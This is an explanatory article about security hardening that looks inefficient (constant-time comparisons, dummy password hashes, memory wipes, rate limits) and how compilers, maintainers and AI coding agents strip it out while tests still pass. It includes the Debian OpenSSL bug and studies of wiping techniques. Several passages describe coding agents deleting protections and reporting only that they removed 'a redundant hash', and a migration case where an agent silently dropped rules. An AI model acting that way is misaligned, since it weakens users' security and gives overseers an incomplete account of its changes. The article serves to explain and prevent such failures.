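# Security code that looks inefficient and is removed by coding agents

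## Security code that looks wasteful

Hardening is code or settings that make a program harder to attack without adding a feature. For example, a password check may run slowly on purpose, and a function may overwrite memory that no later line reads, or compute a result and discard it. Much hardening looks wasteful to a reader who does not have the attack in mind, and programmers, compilers and coding agents all remove code that looks wasteful. A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits a codebase and runs tools such as tests, with little step-by-step direction. When asked to simplify or speed up a program, it can delete a protection while every test still passes.

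The tests pass because ordinary tests check functional behaviour, meaning the outputs a program gives for its inputs. A test of a login page checks that the page accepts the right password and rejects a wrong one. A security property limits what an attacker can learn or do, whether or not this shows in the outputs. For example, someone who obtains a copy of the server's memory must not find old passwords in it. An edit can break this property without changing any of the login page's replies.

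*The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization* (D'Silva, Payer and Song, 2015) named the version of this problem that occurs in compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. The gap opens when an optimization preserves what the code computes but breaks a security guarantee that the programmer wrote into it. The analysis depends on what an observer can see, which the paper describes with two functions. The function *vis* picks out the states of the running program that are visible to the observer, and *obs* gives what the observer sees in those states. Two programs are equivalent for that observer if each can produce every sequence of observations that the other can.

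In a small example adapted from theirs, one program sets x to 5 and y to x + 1, and another sets x to 3 and y to x + 3. Both end with y equal to 6, so an observer who sees only the final value of y cannot tell them apart, but an observer who can also read x can. A test suite resembles the first observer. Two programs can be equivalent under the test suite and still reveal different things to an attacker who times them or reads a memory dump.

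The best-known example is constant-time comparison. When a server checks a secret token sent by a client, an ordinary comparison stops at the first wrong byte. Deno's guide *Compare secrets in constant time* explains that a guess with a correct first byte therefore takes measurably longer to reject. An attacker can try all 256 values of the first byte, keep the slowest and move on to the second. Finding a 32-byte token this way takes at most 8,192 different guesses (each repeated to average out network noise) instead of up to 2^256. The fix is a function that always compares every byte, such as PHP's `hash_equals()`, which Paragon Initiative Enterprises (2015) recommended for this purpose. Both versions return the same answer, and the unsafe one is faster. After a security review found the unsafe version in the database RavenDB, its developer Ayende wrote in *Non-Constant Time Secret Comparison*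 that, apart from the leak, the code "works perfectly".

### What a compiler must keep

Compilers rewrite programs under a published rule, so for them it is possible to say exactly what "the same behaviour" covers. The as-if rule lets a compiler change a program in any way that leaves its observable behaviour the same. The C++ standard's *General principles* define this through an abstract machine, an imaginary computer that carries out the program as written. Real compiled code need not resemble that machine inside. It must "emulate (only) the observable behavior of the abstract machine", which means that, for the same program and input, it must behave observably like one of the executions open to the abstract machine. Three things count as observable:

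- accesses to volatile objects, which must follow the abstract machine strictly;
- data that the program hands to its surroundings for writing into files;
- input and output on interactive devices, so that a prompt reaches the user before the program waits for a reply.

The compiler may change everything else. According to a footnote to the rule, it can skip a computation if it can deduce that nothing uses the value and that skipping it has no effect on observable behaviour. The guarantee that observable behaviour is preserved weakens once a program performs an operation that the language leaves undefined, such as overflowing a signed integer. The list of what counts as observable has changed little in almost forty years. In *Semi constant expressions*, Gwyn (1989) called the phrase "observable behavior" "my own terminology" and gave much the same items from the draft C standard of the day: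 program output, changes to files and accesses to volatile objects.

The C keyword `volatile` tells the compiler that reading or writing a variable matters in itself, so the compiler must keep a write even if the program never reads the value back. Its classic use is for a memory address wired to a hardware device, where a write may start a motor. The protection is narrower than many programmers assume. According to a paper presented to WG14, the C standards committee, the standard guarantees it only for objects that are themselves declared `volatile`. The guarantee does not cover an ordinary variable accessed through a pointer to volatile data, although much existing code depends on the compiler preserving such accesses.

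Termination is not among the three items of the C++ list. The developers of CompCert, a C compiler with a mathematical proof of its correctness, do include it. They define observable behaviour as the record of all input, output and volatile operations, plus whether the program ends and whether it ends normally or in an error. The C standard, by contrast, lets compilers assume that certain loops end, so that they can delete empty ones. CERT's secure coding rule *MSC06-C. Beware of compiler optimizations* quotes the clause, which covers loops that perform no input or output, access nothing volatile and do not synchronize with other threads, unless the loop condition is a constant, as in `while (1)`. WG21's *Trivial infinite loops are not undefined behavior*, a proposal to the C++ committee, describes a similar assumption in C++ for whole threads. Neither language protects a loop written only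 to use up time.

None of these definitions covers time or memory. CompCert's manual lists execution time and memory consumption as the notable exceptions to what counts as observable, and D'Silva and colleagues add that language standards often leave stack usage and power consumption open too. They also explain that a function's local variables cease to exist in the abstract machine when the function returns, while in a real computer their bytes stay in memory until something overwrites them. A compiler that removes an unread write to such a variable, which is called dead-store elimination, can therefore leave a secret in memory without changing anything the abstract machine can represent.

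D'Silva and colleagues built an example of a timing leak in which a function takes one of two branches depending on a key. The programmer gave both branches the same work, three multiplications and three additions, so that the running time would not reveal which one ran. In one branch the three calculations are identical, so a standard optimization computes the value once and multiplies it by three. The function still returns the same number, but the two branches no longer take the same time.

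People disagree about whether any of this is the compiler's fault. According to *Silent Bugs Matter*, by Xu, Lu and colleagues, compiler developers expect programmers to follow the language specification and know its assumptions, while programmers may wrongly believe their code is secure. D'Silva and colleagues decline to call the compilers buggy for failing to meet a requirement that nobody had set. Their view seems fairer, since a rule protecting every unused computation would forbid most optimization.

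It can be hard to tell whether a compiler has introduced a security bug. *CISB-Bench* (Pradhan, Saini and colleagues, 2026) collects 429 short C programs from bug reports on GCC and LLVM, two major compiler projects. Two reviewers judged whether the compiler had introduced a security bug in each program. They had the source code, the compiler's intermediate output and the bug reports, but still disagreed on 60 programs, which a third researcher decided. The final verdict was yes for 280 of the 429. That figure can't be used to estimate how common such bugs are, because the researchers had picked reports that showed signs of a security problem. It also includes plain compiler errors alongside optimizations that obey the standard. In the largest group of the 149 rejected programs, 86 in all, the compiler's behaviour was judged equivalent or benign.

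### What a refactoring promises to keep

People who refactor code by hand work to a looser standard. Fowler (2004), in *Definition Of Refactoring*, describes refactoring as changing a program's internal structure "without changing its observable behavior", so that the program is easier to understand and modify. The C++ standard also uses the term "observable behavior", but Fowler's definition doesn't list what the term covers, as the standard does.

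Opdyke, whose doctoral thesis introduced the term refactoring, gave an older and more precise definition, which required that the same set of inputs should give the same set of outputs before and after the change. Opdyke set out seven properties for a programmer to check, including distinct class names, compatible function signatures and assignments that respect types. *On Preserving the Behavior in Software Refactoring* (AlOmar, Mkaouer and colleagues, 2021) lists all seven in its review of 28 studies. A programmer could satisfy all of them and still replace a constant-time comparison with an ordinary one.

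*A Survey of Software Refactoring* (Mens and Tourwé, 2004) observes that authors rarely define behaviour precisely, and that in many fields producing the same outputs for the same inputs is not enough. Its examples are real-time software, where execution time is part of the behaviour, embedded software, where memory and power use also count, and safety-critical software. Security is not among them. For everyday work, the survey describes a pragmatic substitute, which is to treat an extensive set of tests that still passes after a change as good evidence that the change preserved behaviour, but this evidence covers only what the tests observe.

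XP123's *Limits of Refactoring* shows that even ordinary algebra, such as replacing `3 * a + 3 * b` with `3 * (a + b)`, could change what a program prints if the program times itself. A programmer who wanted complete safety could therefore never change anything that affects performance, which the article rightly dismisses as ridiculous. It advises programmers to know where the dangerous places are and to take more care there.

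Tools for coding agents make the same loosely defined promise to preserve behavior. Anthropic's *Code Simplifier*, an add-on for Claude Code whose page lists 346,763 installs, offers to clean up recently changed code while "preserving all original functionality and behavior". Its description also includes eliminating redundant code. These aims are compatible for most code, but they conflict when the redundant code provides the protection, and the word "behavior" does not establish which aim takes priority.

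### A login handler

The pseudocode below shows a plain login handler, which takes a name and password and decides whether to let the user in. It stores passwords with bcrypt, a deliberately slow hash function. A hash function turns a password into a string that can't be directly converted back.

```
 1  BCRYPT_COST = 12            # also used when an account is created
 2  DUMMY_HASH  = bcrypt_hash(random_text(), BCRYPT_COST)
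 3
 4  function login(request):
 5      if not rate_limit_allows(request.username, request.address):
 6          return reply(429, "Too many attempts, try again later")
 7
 8      password = read_password(request)        # a buffer of bytes
 9      user = find_user(request.username)
10      if user exists:
11          ok = bcrypt_verify(password, user.hash)
12      else:
13          bcrypt_verify(password, DUMMY_HASH)  # result ignored
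14          ok = false
15      fill_with_zeros(password)
16
17      if ok: answer = reply(200, account_page(user))
18      else:  answer = reply(401, "Wrong name or password")
19      answer.header["Cache-Control"] = "no-store"
20      return answer
```

Five protections sit in these twenty lines, and an optimizer, human or machine, has a reasonable question about each.

| Line | Protection | Why an optimizer would question it |
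|---|---|---|
| 1 | bcrypt cost of 12 | A lower number gives the same yes or no in less time. |
| 5 | Rate limit check | It adds a lookup to every request and almost never refuses an honest user. |
| 13 | Dummy hash | It does the slowest work in the function for an account that does not exist, and nothing reads the result. |
| 15 | Wipe of the password buffer | It writes to memory that the program never reads again. |
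| 19 | `no-store` header | It forbids the browser to keep a copy, so the same page has to travel again. |

A compiler that obeys the as-if rule could remove only two of the five. It may remove the wipe on line 15 if that is an ordinary write to memory. In principle, it may also remove the dummy hash on line 13 if it can analyze the code of `bcrypt_verify` and establish that the call has no side effects. It must keep the other three because they affect what the program sends or stores.

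Someone who refactors with the tests as a guide has no such limits. They can remove all five, and a test that logs in once with a good password and once with a bad one will still pass. The header is an output, but a test that checks only the status code and the page will not detect its absence. A missing rate limit is even harder to catch because the reply to each individual guess is still correct. Only a test that sends a long run of wrong passwords would show that the server no longer blocks repeated guesses.

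Better analysis of the code alone would not show whether a wipe is needed. In the discussion under an earlier copy of CERT's rule on the wiki of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), David Svoboda agreed that a tool could predict when a compiler will remove a wipe, but doubted that it could determine whether the removal was undesirable. Somebody would first have to establish which code is critical, and no line in the handler above records that.

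## How an agent comes to remove it

A coding agent removes a protection in four steps. Something draws its attention to the code, it guesses what the code is for, it edits the code, and it runs a check that passes. Each step can look reasonable. In the login handler above, the slow call on line 13 makes the server take as long to reject an unknown username as a known one, so an outsider cannot learn from the timing which names have accounts. An agent might notice that the line discards the call's result, take the call for a leftover, delete it and run the login tests. The tests pass, and the agent reports that it removed a redundant hash.

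The most direct trigger is a request to simplify the code or make it faster. Measurements of running time can have the same effect. A profiler, which records where a program spends its time, is likely to put bcrypt near the top of the list for a service that mainly handles logins. An agent told to speed up the slowest part will then look at line 1. A slow test suite also leads an agent to that line. If one hash takes a quarter of a second and 400 tests each create a user, the suite spends 100 seconds on hashing.

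Warnings can also prompt an agent to remove security code. A linter, which checks source code for questionable patterns without running it, may report that line 13 ignores a return value, or that a pause after a failed login blocks other work. Both warnings are accurate, and an agent can silence either one by deleting the line it flags.

### Routine cleanup

Some tools routinely look for wasteful code. Anthropic's Code Simplifier "works proactively on your recently modified code", according to its page, so a wipe that a developer has just added is among the first things it will examine. Anthropic's *Commands*, the command reference for Claude Code, describes a similar command, `/simplify`, which starts four review agents in parallel, including one that checks efficiency, and applies their fixes. The review does not look for correctness bugs. Developers must run separate commands to find those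 and security vulnerabilities.

A team can also make cleanup part of every commit (a saved set of changes). If a project has its own skill (a file of instructions that the agent loads for a task) named `simplify`, recent versions of Claude Code instruct the agent to run it right before each commit, unless the commit changes only documentation or tests. According to Anthropic's documentation, the built-in `/simplify` does not trigger this rule.

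Nous Research's *Simplify Code*, a skill for the Hermes agent, lists what an efficiency reviewer should look for, including "unnecessary work", with redundant computation as the first example, and "heavy/blocking work on startup or per-request paths". The dummy hash on line 13 fits the first description, and the real password check on line 11 fits the second.

The same instructions contain more safeguards than most. Before a reviewer proposes a removal, it must run `git blame`, a command that shows which commit last changed each line, to find out why the line exists. If the purpose remains unclear, the reviewer marks its confidence as low. The skill also sorts edits by risk:

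| Tier | Meaning | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Proven not to affect behaviour, such as an unused import | Applies the edit, then runs tests |
| CAREFUL | Improves the code without changing its meaning, such as a new name for a local variable | Applies the edit one file at a time, with tests after each |
| RISKY | May change behaviour or break something other programs rely on | Leaves the decision to a person |

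Security code has no tier of its own. The examples of risky edits include a "memory lifecycle change", which could cover the wipe on line 15. But an agent that sees only a write to memory that nothing reads could just as easily classify removing the wipe as safe. The agent's final check runs only the tests for the files it touched, so a test of the login rate limit may never run if the project keeps it with the network code. However, *Simplify Code* runs only when the user asks for it. *Simplify Recent Changes*, the equivalent skill in Qwen Code, also reviews for efficiency and has the agent apply "straightforward cleanup improvements" directly.

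Whether an instruction to preserve functionality covers a delay or a wipe depends on how the agent interprets it. The instructions for Anthropic's Code Simplifier include "Never change what the code does - only how it does it". Read literally, this protects the wipe on line 15, but it also protects every redundant line the tool is meant to remove, so the agent has to decide which effects count. There is slightly more reason to preserve a delay than a wipe, because a user could notice the delay by timing the code, but people who ask for faster code also want shorter waits.

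### Guessing what a line is for

An agent can look for a line's purpose in names, comments, callers, tests and the project's history. *Code Simplification*, another published skill, requires the agent to check callers, tests and `git blame` before removing anything. These clues work well for ordinary code, where a helper that six other functions call is plainly in use.

The signs that code is needed are weaker for the protections in the login handler. The name `DUMMY_HASH` and the comment "result ignored" describe line 13 correctly but don't explain why it is there, and a hurried reader could take both as reasons to delete it. Nothing later in the program depends on line 15. The commit history helps if the message was "hide which usernames exist". If the message was "address review comments" or only a ticket number, the explanation is in a system the agent may not be able to open.

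Security code that looks inefficient was often added after a past attack or failure. PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, calls the odd checks and strict defaults of mature software "scars" for this reason. Its main example is vinext. One Cloudflare engineer used coding agents to build it in a week, for about $1,100, by reimplementing the programming interface of Next.js, a popular web framework. Next.js has an undocumented rule that keeps requests carrying login cookies or authorization headers out of the shared cache. Vinext followed the specification, which did not mention the rule, so the server stored the first logged-in user's response and sent it to every later visitor.

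Vinext was a rewrite from the outside, so its maker could lose a rule without seeing it. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*, a case study by Alves, Politowski and Montandon (2026) shows that an agent can also lose rules when it has the original code. They asked Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, to move twelve features of a shopping mall management system from Visual Basic 6 to C#. For each feature, the agent had the old source files, written conventions for the new version and one standard prompt. It received no human feedback during the migration.

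One of the researchers, who maintains the old system, had listed beforehand 160 rules and 171 database operations that the new version should reproduce. A second engineer checked the rules independently and agreed with the researcher on 149 of them. The agent reproduced 70% of the 331 items overall, with 92% for simple features and 47% for the most complex ones.

The kind of error matters more here than the rate. Of the 100 failures, Alves and colleagues classified six as bad implementations and 94 as omissions, such as a missing validation, database operation or whole neighbouring module. The agent usually carried over explicit rules, written as validations in the main business-logic classes, but tended to miss implicit ones in optional parameters, settings loaded at startup or conditions attached to a form. For example, one form listed only brands with an identifier above zero, which kept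 out invalid records, and the agent dropped that filter in the new version.

Another omission comes close to a security failure. In the old system, a purchase request could stay pending until its approvers had acted on an email. The migrated code never sends the email and creates every request as open, even if no one has approved it. In a third case, the agent correctly rewrote a check for duplicate mobile devices but never connected it to the code that adds or updates a device. The two reviewers disagreed about whether the check counted as preserved. A login rate limit left unconnected in the same way would not stop an attacker.

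The study covers one company's software and one model, and the researchers did not set out to test defences against attackers. The result also applies more to large rewrites than to small edits, because an agent doing a migration must write every rule again and can lose one by overlooking it, while in a cleanup a line stays unless the agent decides to delete it. The result does suggest that an agent is more likely to lose a protection that sits away from the main logic with no stated reason, as most of the protections in the login handler do.

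### The Debian OpenSSL bug

People have made the same mistake without AI. In 2006 the Debian project, which produces a widely used version of Linux, removed one line from its copy of the cryptography library OpenSSL. For almost two years afterward, Debian systems generated keys that an attacker could guess.

OpenSSL makes keys from a pool of unpredictable data. The function `RAND_add` mixes new data into the pool, and `RAND_bytes` produces random bytes from it. Before filling the caller's buffer, `RAND_bytes` also mixed the buffer's existing contents into the pool. Often this was uninitialized memory, which the program had not yet written to. The developers did this deliberately, thinking it might add some unpredictability and could do no harm. *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco* (Cox, 2008) calls the practice mostly "voodoo and wishful thinking".

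Valgrind, a tool that checks a running program for memory errors, issued warnings about the uninitialized memory. These prompted a user to file Debian's *Bug#363516* in April 2006, asking for a generator that ran without them. The warnings pointed to lines 247 and 467 of the same file, which both called `MD_Update(&m,buf,j)` to mix the contents of a buffer into the pool.

Only line 467 was dispensable. It mixed in the old contents of the output buffer, and the OpenSSL developers had already added a switch to turn it off for Purify, a tool similar to Valgrind. Line 247 was inside `RAND_add`. *Debian vulnerability has widespread effects* (Edge, 2008) explains that removing line 247 effectively stopped any unpredictable data from entering the pool, including the random numbers supplied by the operating system.

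On 1 May, Debian's maintainer asked the OpenSSL developers' mailing list about removing both lines. He wrote that he had "no idea what effect this really has on the RNG" (the random number generator), and guessed that the pool might receive less entropy, or unpredictability. His message gave the line numbers but not the function names. Someone with an OpenSSL address answered, "If it helps with debugging, I'm in favor of removing them." A second reply also favoured the change.

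Debian marked the bug as fixed on 14 May 2006, but that first edit had no effect. *DSA 1571 vulnerability first introduced in 0.9.8c-1* (Kinkhorst, 2008) reports that the maintainer had changed a copy of the file that the build did not compile. A later version moved the edited file to the right place. Debian's official warning, *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator* (Weimer, 2008), dates that version's upload to 17 September 2006.

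Afterwards everything seemed to work. `RAND_bytes` was supposed to return an error if the pool held too little entropy, but it relied on a running estimate, which `RAND_add` kept raising while adding nothing to the pool. The only part of the input that still varied much was the process ID, the number the operating system gives each running program. For a given type and size of SSH key (used to log in to remote machines), a Debian system could therefore produce only 32,767 different keys. An attacker could generate all of them in advance and try each in turn.

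Cox could not think of a plausible test that would have caught this. He points out that the output of any single run still looked perfectly random, but two machines had a good chance of producing the same output. Even a test that started a thousand programs on one machine would probably have produced a thousand different keys, because Linux normally assigns process IDs in sequence.

Debian announced the flaw on 13 May 2008, nearly twenty months after the faulty upload. Its discoverer, Luciano Bello, found it by accident when a project that needed many prime numbers kept producing duplicates, according to a comment under Cox's article. *I discovered the Debian OpenSSL bug* (2024) describes another user who came across the flaw almost a year before the announcement and did not report it. The fix could not repair existing keys. Böck (2024), in *16 years of CVE-2008-0166*, collected 355,055 records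 with keys that mail servers use to sign email and found 855 that still carried keys from the flawed version.

*Thoughtfulness on the OpenSSL bug* argues that people sometimes believe they understand code when they do not, so they cannot tell when to apply the rule, common in verdicts at the time, that nobody should fix a bug they do not understand. The same problem affects coding agents, since an instruction to flag uncertain cases works only if the agent notices that it is uncertain. The Debian maintainer did notice and asked, but the people who answered lacked the context. Hudson (2008), in *The actual change*, describes two identical lines, one safe to remove and the other "most certainly" not, and admits to missing the difference on a first reading of the edit.

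### What "make this faster" authorizes

One reader of Cox's article objected that agreeing to a removal "if it helps with debugging" does not mean agreeing to it in the version that everyone installs. Cox had thought the exchange was about the released version, but conceded that the other reading was possible. A request to make code faster is similarly ambiguous, because the person making it seldom lists what the agent may give up for speed.

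Read literally, "make this faster" permits any edit that reduces the running time and breaks no stated requirement. This reading has advantages, because the user owns the program and may have good reasons that the agent cannot see, and an agent that invents a purpose for every slow line will leave a lot of waste in place. But the literal reading would also permit removing the password check from a login handler and letting everybody in. An agent rejects that edit because it knows what a login is for or because a test fails, whereas removing line 13 does not make any test fail.

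An agent that reads a request purposively considers what the user wants the program to keep doing once it is faster. For a login page, that includes keeping strangers out, even if the request did not mention it. This is the better default, mainly because its mistakes are much less serious and easier to find. If the agent keeps a useless slow line, the program stays a little slower and the line will show up in the next profile, whereas a deleted protection may go unnoticed for years.

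Under the purposive reading, the agent may still change hardening code. Sometimes the user does want that code to run faster, most clearly when the test suite is slow. Tests with invented passwords have no secrets to protect, so they can use a much faster hash. But if the agent speeds up the tests by lowering `BCRYPT_COST` on line 1, every new account in the live service also gets a weaker hash. A separate setting that only the tests load makes them just as fast without weakening the live hashes.

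A user may also want a lower bcrypt cost in the live service, perhaps because the server cannot keep up with logins. The request "Set the bcrypt cost to 10" specifies the protection and its new value, so the agent should make the change and mention that stolen hashes will be easier to crack. If the user only asks to "make login faster", the agent can often do so without weakening the hash, for instance by speeding up the database lookup on line 7. If further speedup would require weakening code that handles secrets, checks identity or limits what outsiders can do, the agent should ask first. It should also ask when it cannot explain why a slow line in such code is there.

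A user who gets twenty questions about harmless edits will start approving them unread, so the agent should save its questions for cases like these and include the context in each one. For line 13, it could ask whether to remove the hash while explaining that the hash seems to hide which usernames exist, that removing it would speed up replies only for unknown names, and that outsiders could then find valid accounts by timing the server. If the agent asked only whether to remove an unused result, the user would be likely to say yes quickly. When nobody is there to answer during a cleanup before a commit, the agent can leave the line alone and list it in its summary as a possible optimization it did not make.

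## Erasing secrets from memory

A wipe, also called zeroing or zeroization, overwrites a secret in memory once the program no longer needs it. Line 15 of the login handler does this for the password. Programs need wipes because when they free a buffer, the memory allocator only marks the space as available, and the old bytes stay there until something else overwrites them.

By the time a server has checked a password, copies of it may exist in several places:

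- the heap, from which a program requests buffers while it runs;
- the stack, where functions keep their local variables;
- the processor's registers, whose contents the compiler copies ("spills") to the stack when it runs short of them;
- swap space, the part of the disk to which the operating system moves memory contents when memory is full;
- crash dumps, files that record a program's memory when it fails so that developers can find out why.

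Attackers have read leftover secrets both over the internet and with physical access to the machine. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL announced in April 2014, let a client send a short message, claim it was up to 64 kilobytes long, and ask the server to send it back. The server's reply contained the message and whatever lay after it in memory. Attackers could repeat the request as often as they liked, and the replies could include passwords and the server's private key.

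In 2008, a group led by researchers at Princeton University showed that someone with physical access to a computer can read secrets from its memory without exploiting a software flaw. Memory chips keep their contents for seconds after the power goes off, and for minutes if someone cools them, for example with an upturned can of compressed air. The researchers restarted computers with a small program that copied the memory, and found the keys to encrypted disks in the copy. These "cold-boot" attacks can expose whatever was in memory when the machine lost power.

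*Dead Store Elimination (Still) Considered Harmful* (Yang, Johannesmeyer and colleagues, 2017) mentions an attack on OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote machines, that combined a memory leak with faulty wipes. The attack let a malicious server read a user's private keys. OpenSSH's developers fixed the flaw in January 2016.

Wiping a secret from memory reduces what an attacker can find there, though it can't stop the attacker from reading memory. It helps most with secrets that a program needs only briefly. A web server may need to keep its private key in memory for as long as it runs, but it needs a user's password for less than a second.

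### How a compiler deletes a wipe

The C function below, shortened from an example by Yang and colleagues, checks a password that the caller has put in a heap buffer, then wipes and frees the buffer.

```
1  int login_ok(const char *user, char *password) {
2      int ok = password_matches(user, password);
3      memset(password, 0, PASSWORD_SIZE);
4      free(password);
5      return ok;
6  }
```

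`memset` is the standard C function for filling memory with one value, here zero. Its behavior is built into compilers, so they can determine that line 3 only writes to the buffer. Line 4 then frees the buffer, and a valid C program cannot read a buffer it has freed. Line 3 is therefore a dead store, a write to memory that the program never reads afterwards. The compiler deletes it, and the machine code goes straight from checking the password to freeing the buffer. The function still returns the right answer, which is all that the as-if rule requires.

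The same thing happens to a local array on the stack. Ojeda (2021) adds in *memset_explicit* that in C++ a wipe at the end of a function may not run even if the compiler keeps it, because an error can make the program leave the function before the wipe.

Programmers have complained about this for more than twenty years. In *Optimizer Removes Code Necessary for Security*, wagnerjd (2002) reported it to the GCC project as a bug. Florian Weimer closed the report six days later, saying the call had no externally visible effect under the C specification. wagnerjd then suggested that the compiler should keep any `memset` that fills memory with zeros. Weimer answered that this would solve only one form of a general problem, and that anyone who depended on wipes would have to inspect the compiled code anyway.

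Yang and colleagues later built something close to that suggestion. Their modified version of the Clang compiler keeps a dead store if the value and length are both constants and the variable is about to go out of use. On a standard set of benchmark programs, the change in speed was within 1%. When dead-store elimination was switched off completely, only one program's speed changed by more than 1%, and that change was within 2%. The programs were not chosen for their wipes, but the results suggest that deleting wipes makes programs very little faster.

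### Which wiping techniques survive

Developers who know about the problem have devised many workarounds. Yang and colleagues surveyed the techniques used in open-source security projects and found none that was both available everywhere and guaranteed to work. The most dependable were functions that the operating system or compiler maker promises to preserve, such as Microsoft's `SecureZeroMemory`, which exists only on Windows.

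Other techniques hide the wipe from the compiler. A programmer can, for example, put the `memset` call in a function in a separate source file, so that a compiler working on one file at a time cannot tell what the function does. This fails under link-time optimization, a build setting that lets the compiler analyze all the files together. A third approach forces the compiler to keep the writes, usually with the keyword `volatile`. Wiping through a pointer to volatile data worked on every compiler the researchers tried, although the C standard does not guarantee that it works on buffers that are not themselves declared `volatile`.

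Some of these techniques look wasteful. Before version 1.0.2, OpenSSL wiped memory by filling it with changing values from a small calculation, then searching the buffer for one of them, so that the compiler could not easily identify the work as unnecessary and remove it. This was slow enough that developers of the anonymity software Tor opened a ticket titled "Choose a faster memwipe implementation". The bcrypt code in musl, a C library for Linux, hashes the real password and then runs the same function on a fixed test password. The second run checks that the code works and overwrites the secrets that the first run left in registers and on the stack. An agent looking for repeated work could easily delete the second run, and every password would still produce the right hash.

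To find out how well real projects erased secrets, Yang and colleagues changed Clang to report each dead store it removed, then compiled eleven well-known security projects with it. They judged by hand which reports concerned wipes and which of those wipes covered sensitive data. The compiler had removed 51 wipes in seven of the projects, 32 of them on sensitive data. OpenVPN, for example, wiped its session keys with a macro that expanded to plain `memset`, and the compiler deleted all eight wipes the researchers found there.

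Only three projects, Bitcoin, OpenSSH and OpenSSL, had a sound wiping function and used it consistently. Four others used a technique that could fail. The remaining four had a sound function, but their developers sometimes called plain `memset` instead.

In *Binsec/Rel*, Daniel, Bardin and Rezk (2022) automated this kind of check for compiled programs. Their tool follows two runs of the same program that differ only in the secret. If the memory remaining when the function returns could differ between the runs, some trace of the secret has survived. They tested 1,156 compiled programs, produced by compiling 17 wiping functions with five versions each of clang and gcc, at optimization levels from `-O0` (none) to `-O3` (the most) and with some individual optimizations switched off.

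| Technique | Functions tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loop, `memset` or `bzero` | 3 | Both compilers delete all three at `-O2` and `-O3`. Older gcc versions delete `bzero` at `-O1` too. |
| Loop that writes through a pointer to volatile data | 2 | The wipe survives everywhere. |
| `memset` called on a pointer to volatile data | 2 | gcc deletes both at `-O2` and `-O3`, and clang deletes one. |
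| Volatile pointer to ordinary data | 2 | gcc deletes both at `-O2` and `-O3`, and clang keeps them. |
| `memset` called through a volatile function pointer | 1 | The wipe survives, but gcc at `-O2` and `-O3` leaves secret data on the stack. |
| `memset` or a loop followed by a memory barrier | 4 | The wipe survives everywhere. |
| `memset` followed by a call to a replaceable ("weak") function | 1 | The wipe survives everywhere. |
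| `explicit_bzero` and `memset_s` | 2 | The wipe survives everywhere. |

Nine of the 17 functions left no secret data in memory in any test. A memory barrier makes the compiler assume that other code may read the memory at that point. A weak function has a similar effect because the linker can replace it with a version that might read the buffer.

A method that passes these tests may still fail to erase a secret. Yang and colleagues rated the weak function as flawed because link-time optimization can defeat it, and they warned that clang could ignore the simplest of the four barriers. Daniel and colleagues could not reproduce that failure, but they still consider the barrier insecure because they attribute its success to how their test program was written. The newest compilers in their study, clang 11 and gcc 10, are also several years old.

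The failure with the volatile function pointer shows how hard it is to judge a wipe from its source code. The program cleared the buffer, but to make the call, gcc first saved a register to the stack, and that register still held secret data. Turning off dead-store elimination does not help here, because the compiler added a copy of the secret and did not delete anything.

### Silicon Labs' Gecko SDK

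In May 2023 the chip maker Silicon Labs published a group of vulnerabilities titled "Key duplication in GSDK". GSDK, the Gecko SDK, is the software kit manufacturers use to build products on the company's chips. GCVE's *CWE-14*, a list of vulnerability records for cases where a compiler removed code that clears memory, names the affected functions, which agree on keys, import them, or encrypt and decrypt messages. In each function, the source code cleared a buffer, but the compiler removed that step, so a copy of key material stayed in memory.

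NVD's *CVE-2023-2481 Detail* (2023), the US government's record of the flaw in key import, lists versions 4.2.1 and earlier as affected. Silicon Labs rated this flaw 5.3 out of 10 and the one in message encryption 3.1, mainly because an attack would be difficult. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation of either. The scores are modest, but the copies were of cryptographic keys, and the source already contained the code that should have removed them.

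Few such cases reach the vulnerability databases. Radical Notion's *CWE-14* lists ten in this category, eight of which are the Gecko SDK flaws. The low count is a poor measure of how often compilers delete wipes. None of the problems Yang and colleagues reported to developers received a vulnerability number, because an attacker would need a second flaw to read the memory.

### A tidy-up that removes the wipe later

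An agent can disable a wipe without deleting it. The following example is constructed. A project has its own wiping function, which writes zeros through a pointer to volatile data, one of the techniques that survived every test by Daniel and colleagues:

```
void wipe(void *buffer, size_t length) {
    volatile unsigned char *p = buffer;
    while (length--) *p++ = 0;
}
```

A coding agent that has been told to simplify the project notices that this loop does the same job as `memset`, one byte at a time. It replaces the two lines in the middle:

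```
void wipe(void *buffer, size_t length) {
    memset(buffer, 0, length);
}
```

The new version is shorter and faster. In benchmarks by Yang and colleagues, the C library's `memset` wrote 16 bytes per instruction, compared with one for the volatile loop. Every caller still calls `wipe`, and a reviewer sees one way of writing zeros replaced by another.

The second stage happens in the compiler. If `wipe` is in the same file as its caller, the compiler can copy the `memset` into the caller, determine that the buffer is freed next, and delete the write. If `wipe` is in its own file, the write probably survives at first, but it may disappear later when someone who hasn't touched any security code turns on link-time optimization to speed up the program.

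Ordinary tests do not catch either stage, and checking by hand can mislead too. A developer who looks at the buffer in a debugger will probably be using an unoptimized build, where `memset` still clears it, while users get the optimized build.

An agent might keep the volatile pointer as a precaution and pass it to `memset`. Daniel and colleagues tested this combination, and both compilers deleted the wipe at `-O2`. The function call discards the volatile qualifier, so keeping it in the source does not protect the wipe.

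Developers make similar choices without an agent, as the four projects with unused wiping functions show. Bitcoin passed the 2017 audit, but its developers may have become less careful since. In February 2026, *Replace memset with memory_cleanse for sensitive data clearing* (embetrix, 2026) proposed replacing several plain `memset` calls in Bitcoin's code for keys and AES encryption with the project's own wiping function.

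Some static analyzers check for this mistake. PVS-Studio's *Examples of errors detected by the V597 diagnostic* lists many `memset` calls that the compiler could delete. But a rule that examines each function separately would not flag the new `wipe`, because the caller owns the buffer and might still be using it. And if an agent deletes a wipe, there is no `memset` left for the rule to match.

Deleting the code that clears secrets from memory can leave a flaw that counts as a vulnerability in itself. In June 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-48984* (2026) recorded such a flaw in pam_usb, which lets people log in to Linux with a USB stick. A helper function freed buffers that held authentication data without clearing them first. The flaw scored 4.7, about the same as those in the Gecko SDK.

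### Wiping functions in late 2026

C23, the 2023 edition of the C standard, added `memset_explicit`, a function for erasing secrets that takes the same arguments as `memset`. The committee had trouble stating what the function should guarantee, because leftover bytes do not exist in the standard's abstract machine. It therefore stated the function's purpose, which is to make the sensitive information "inaccessible", and added a footnote saying that the write should always take place regardless of optimization.

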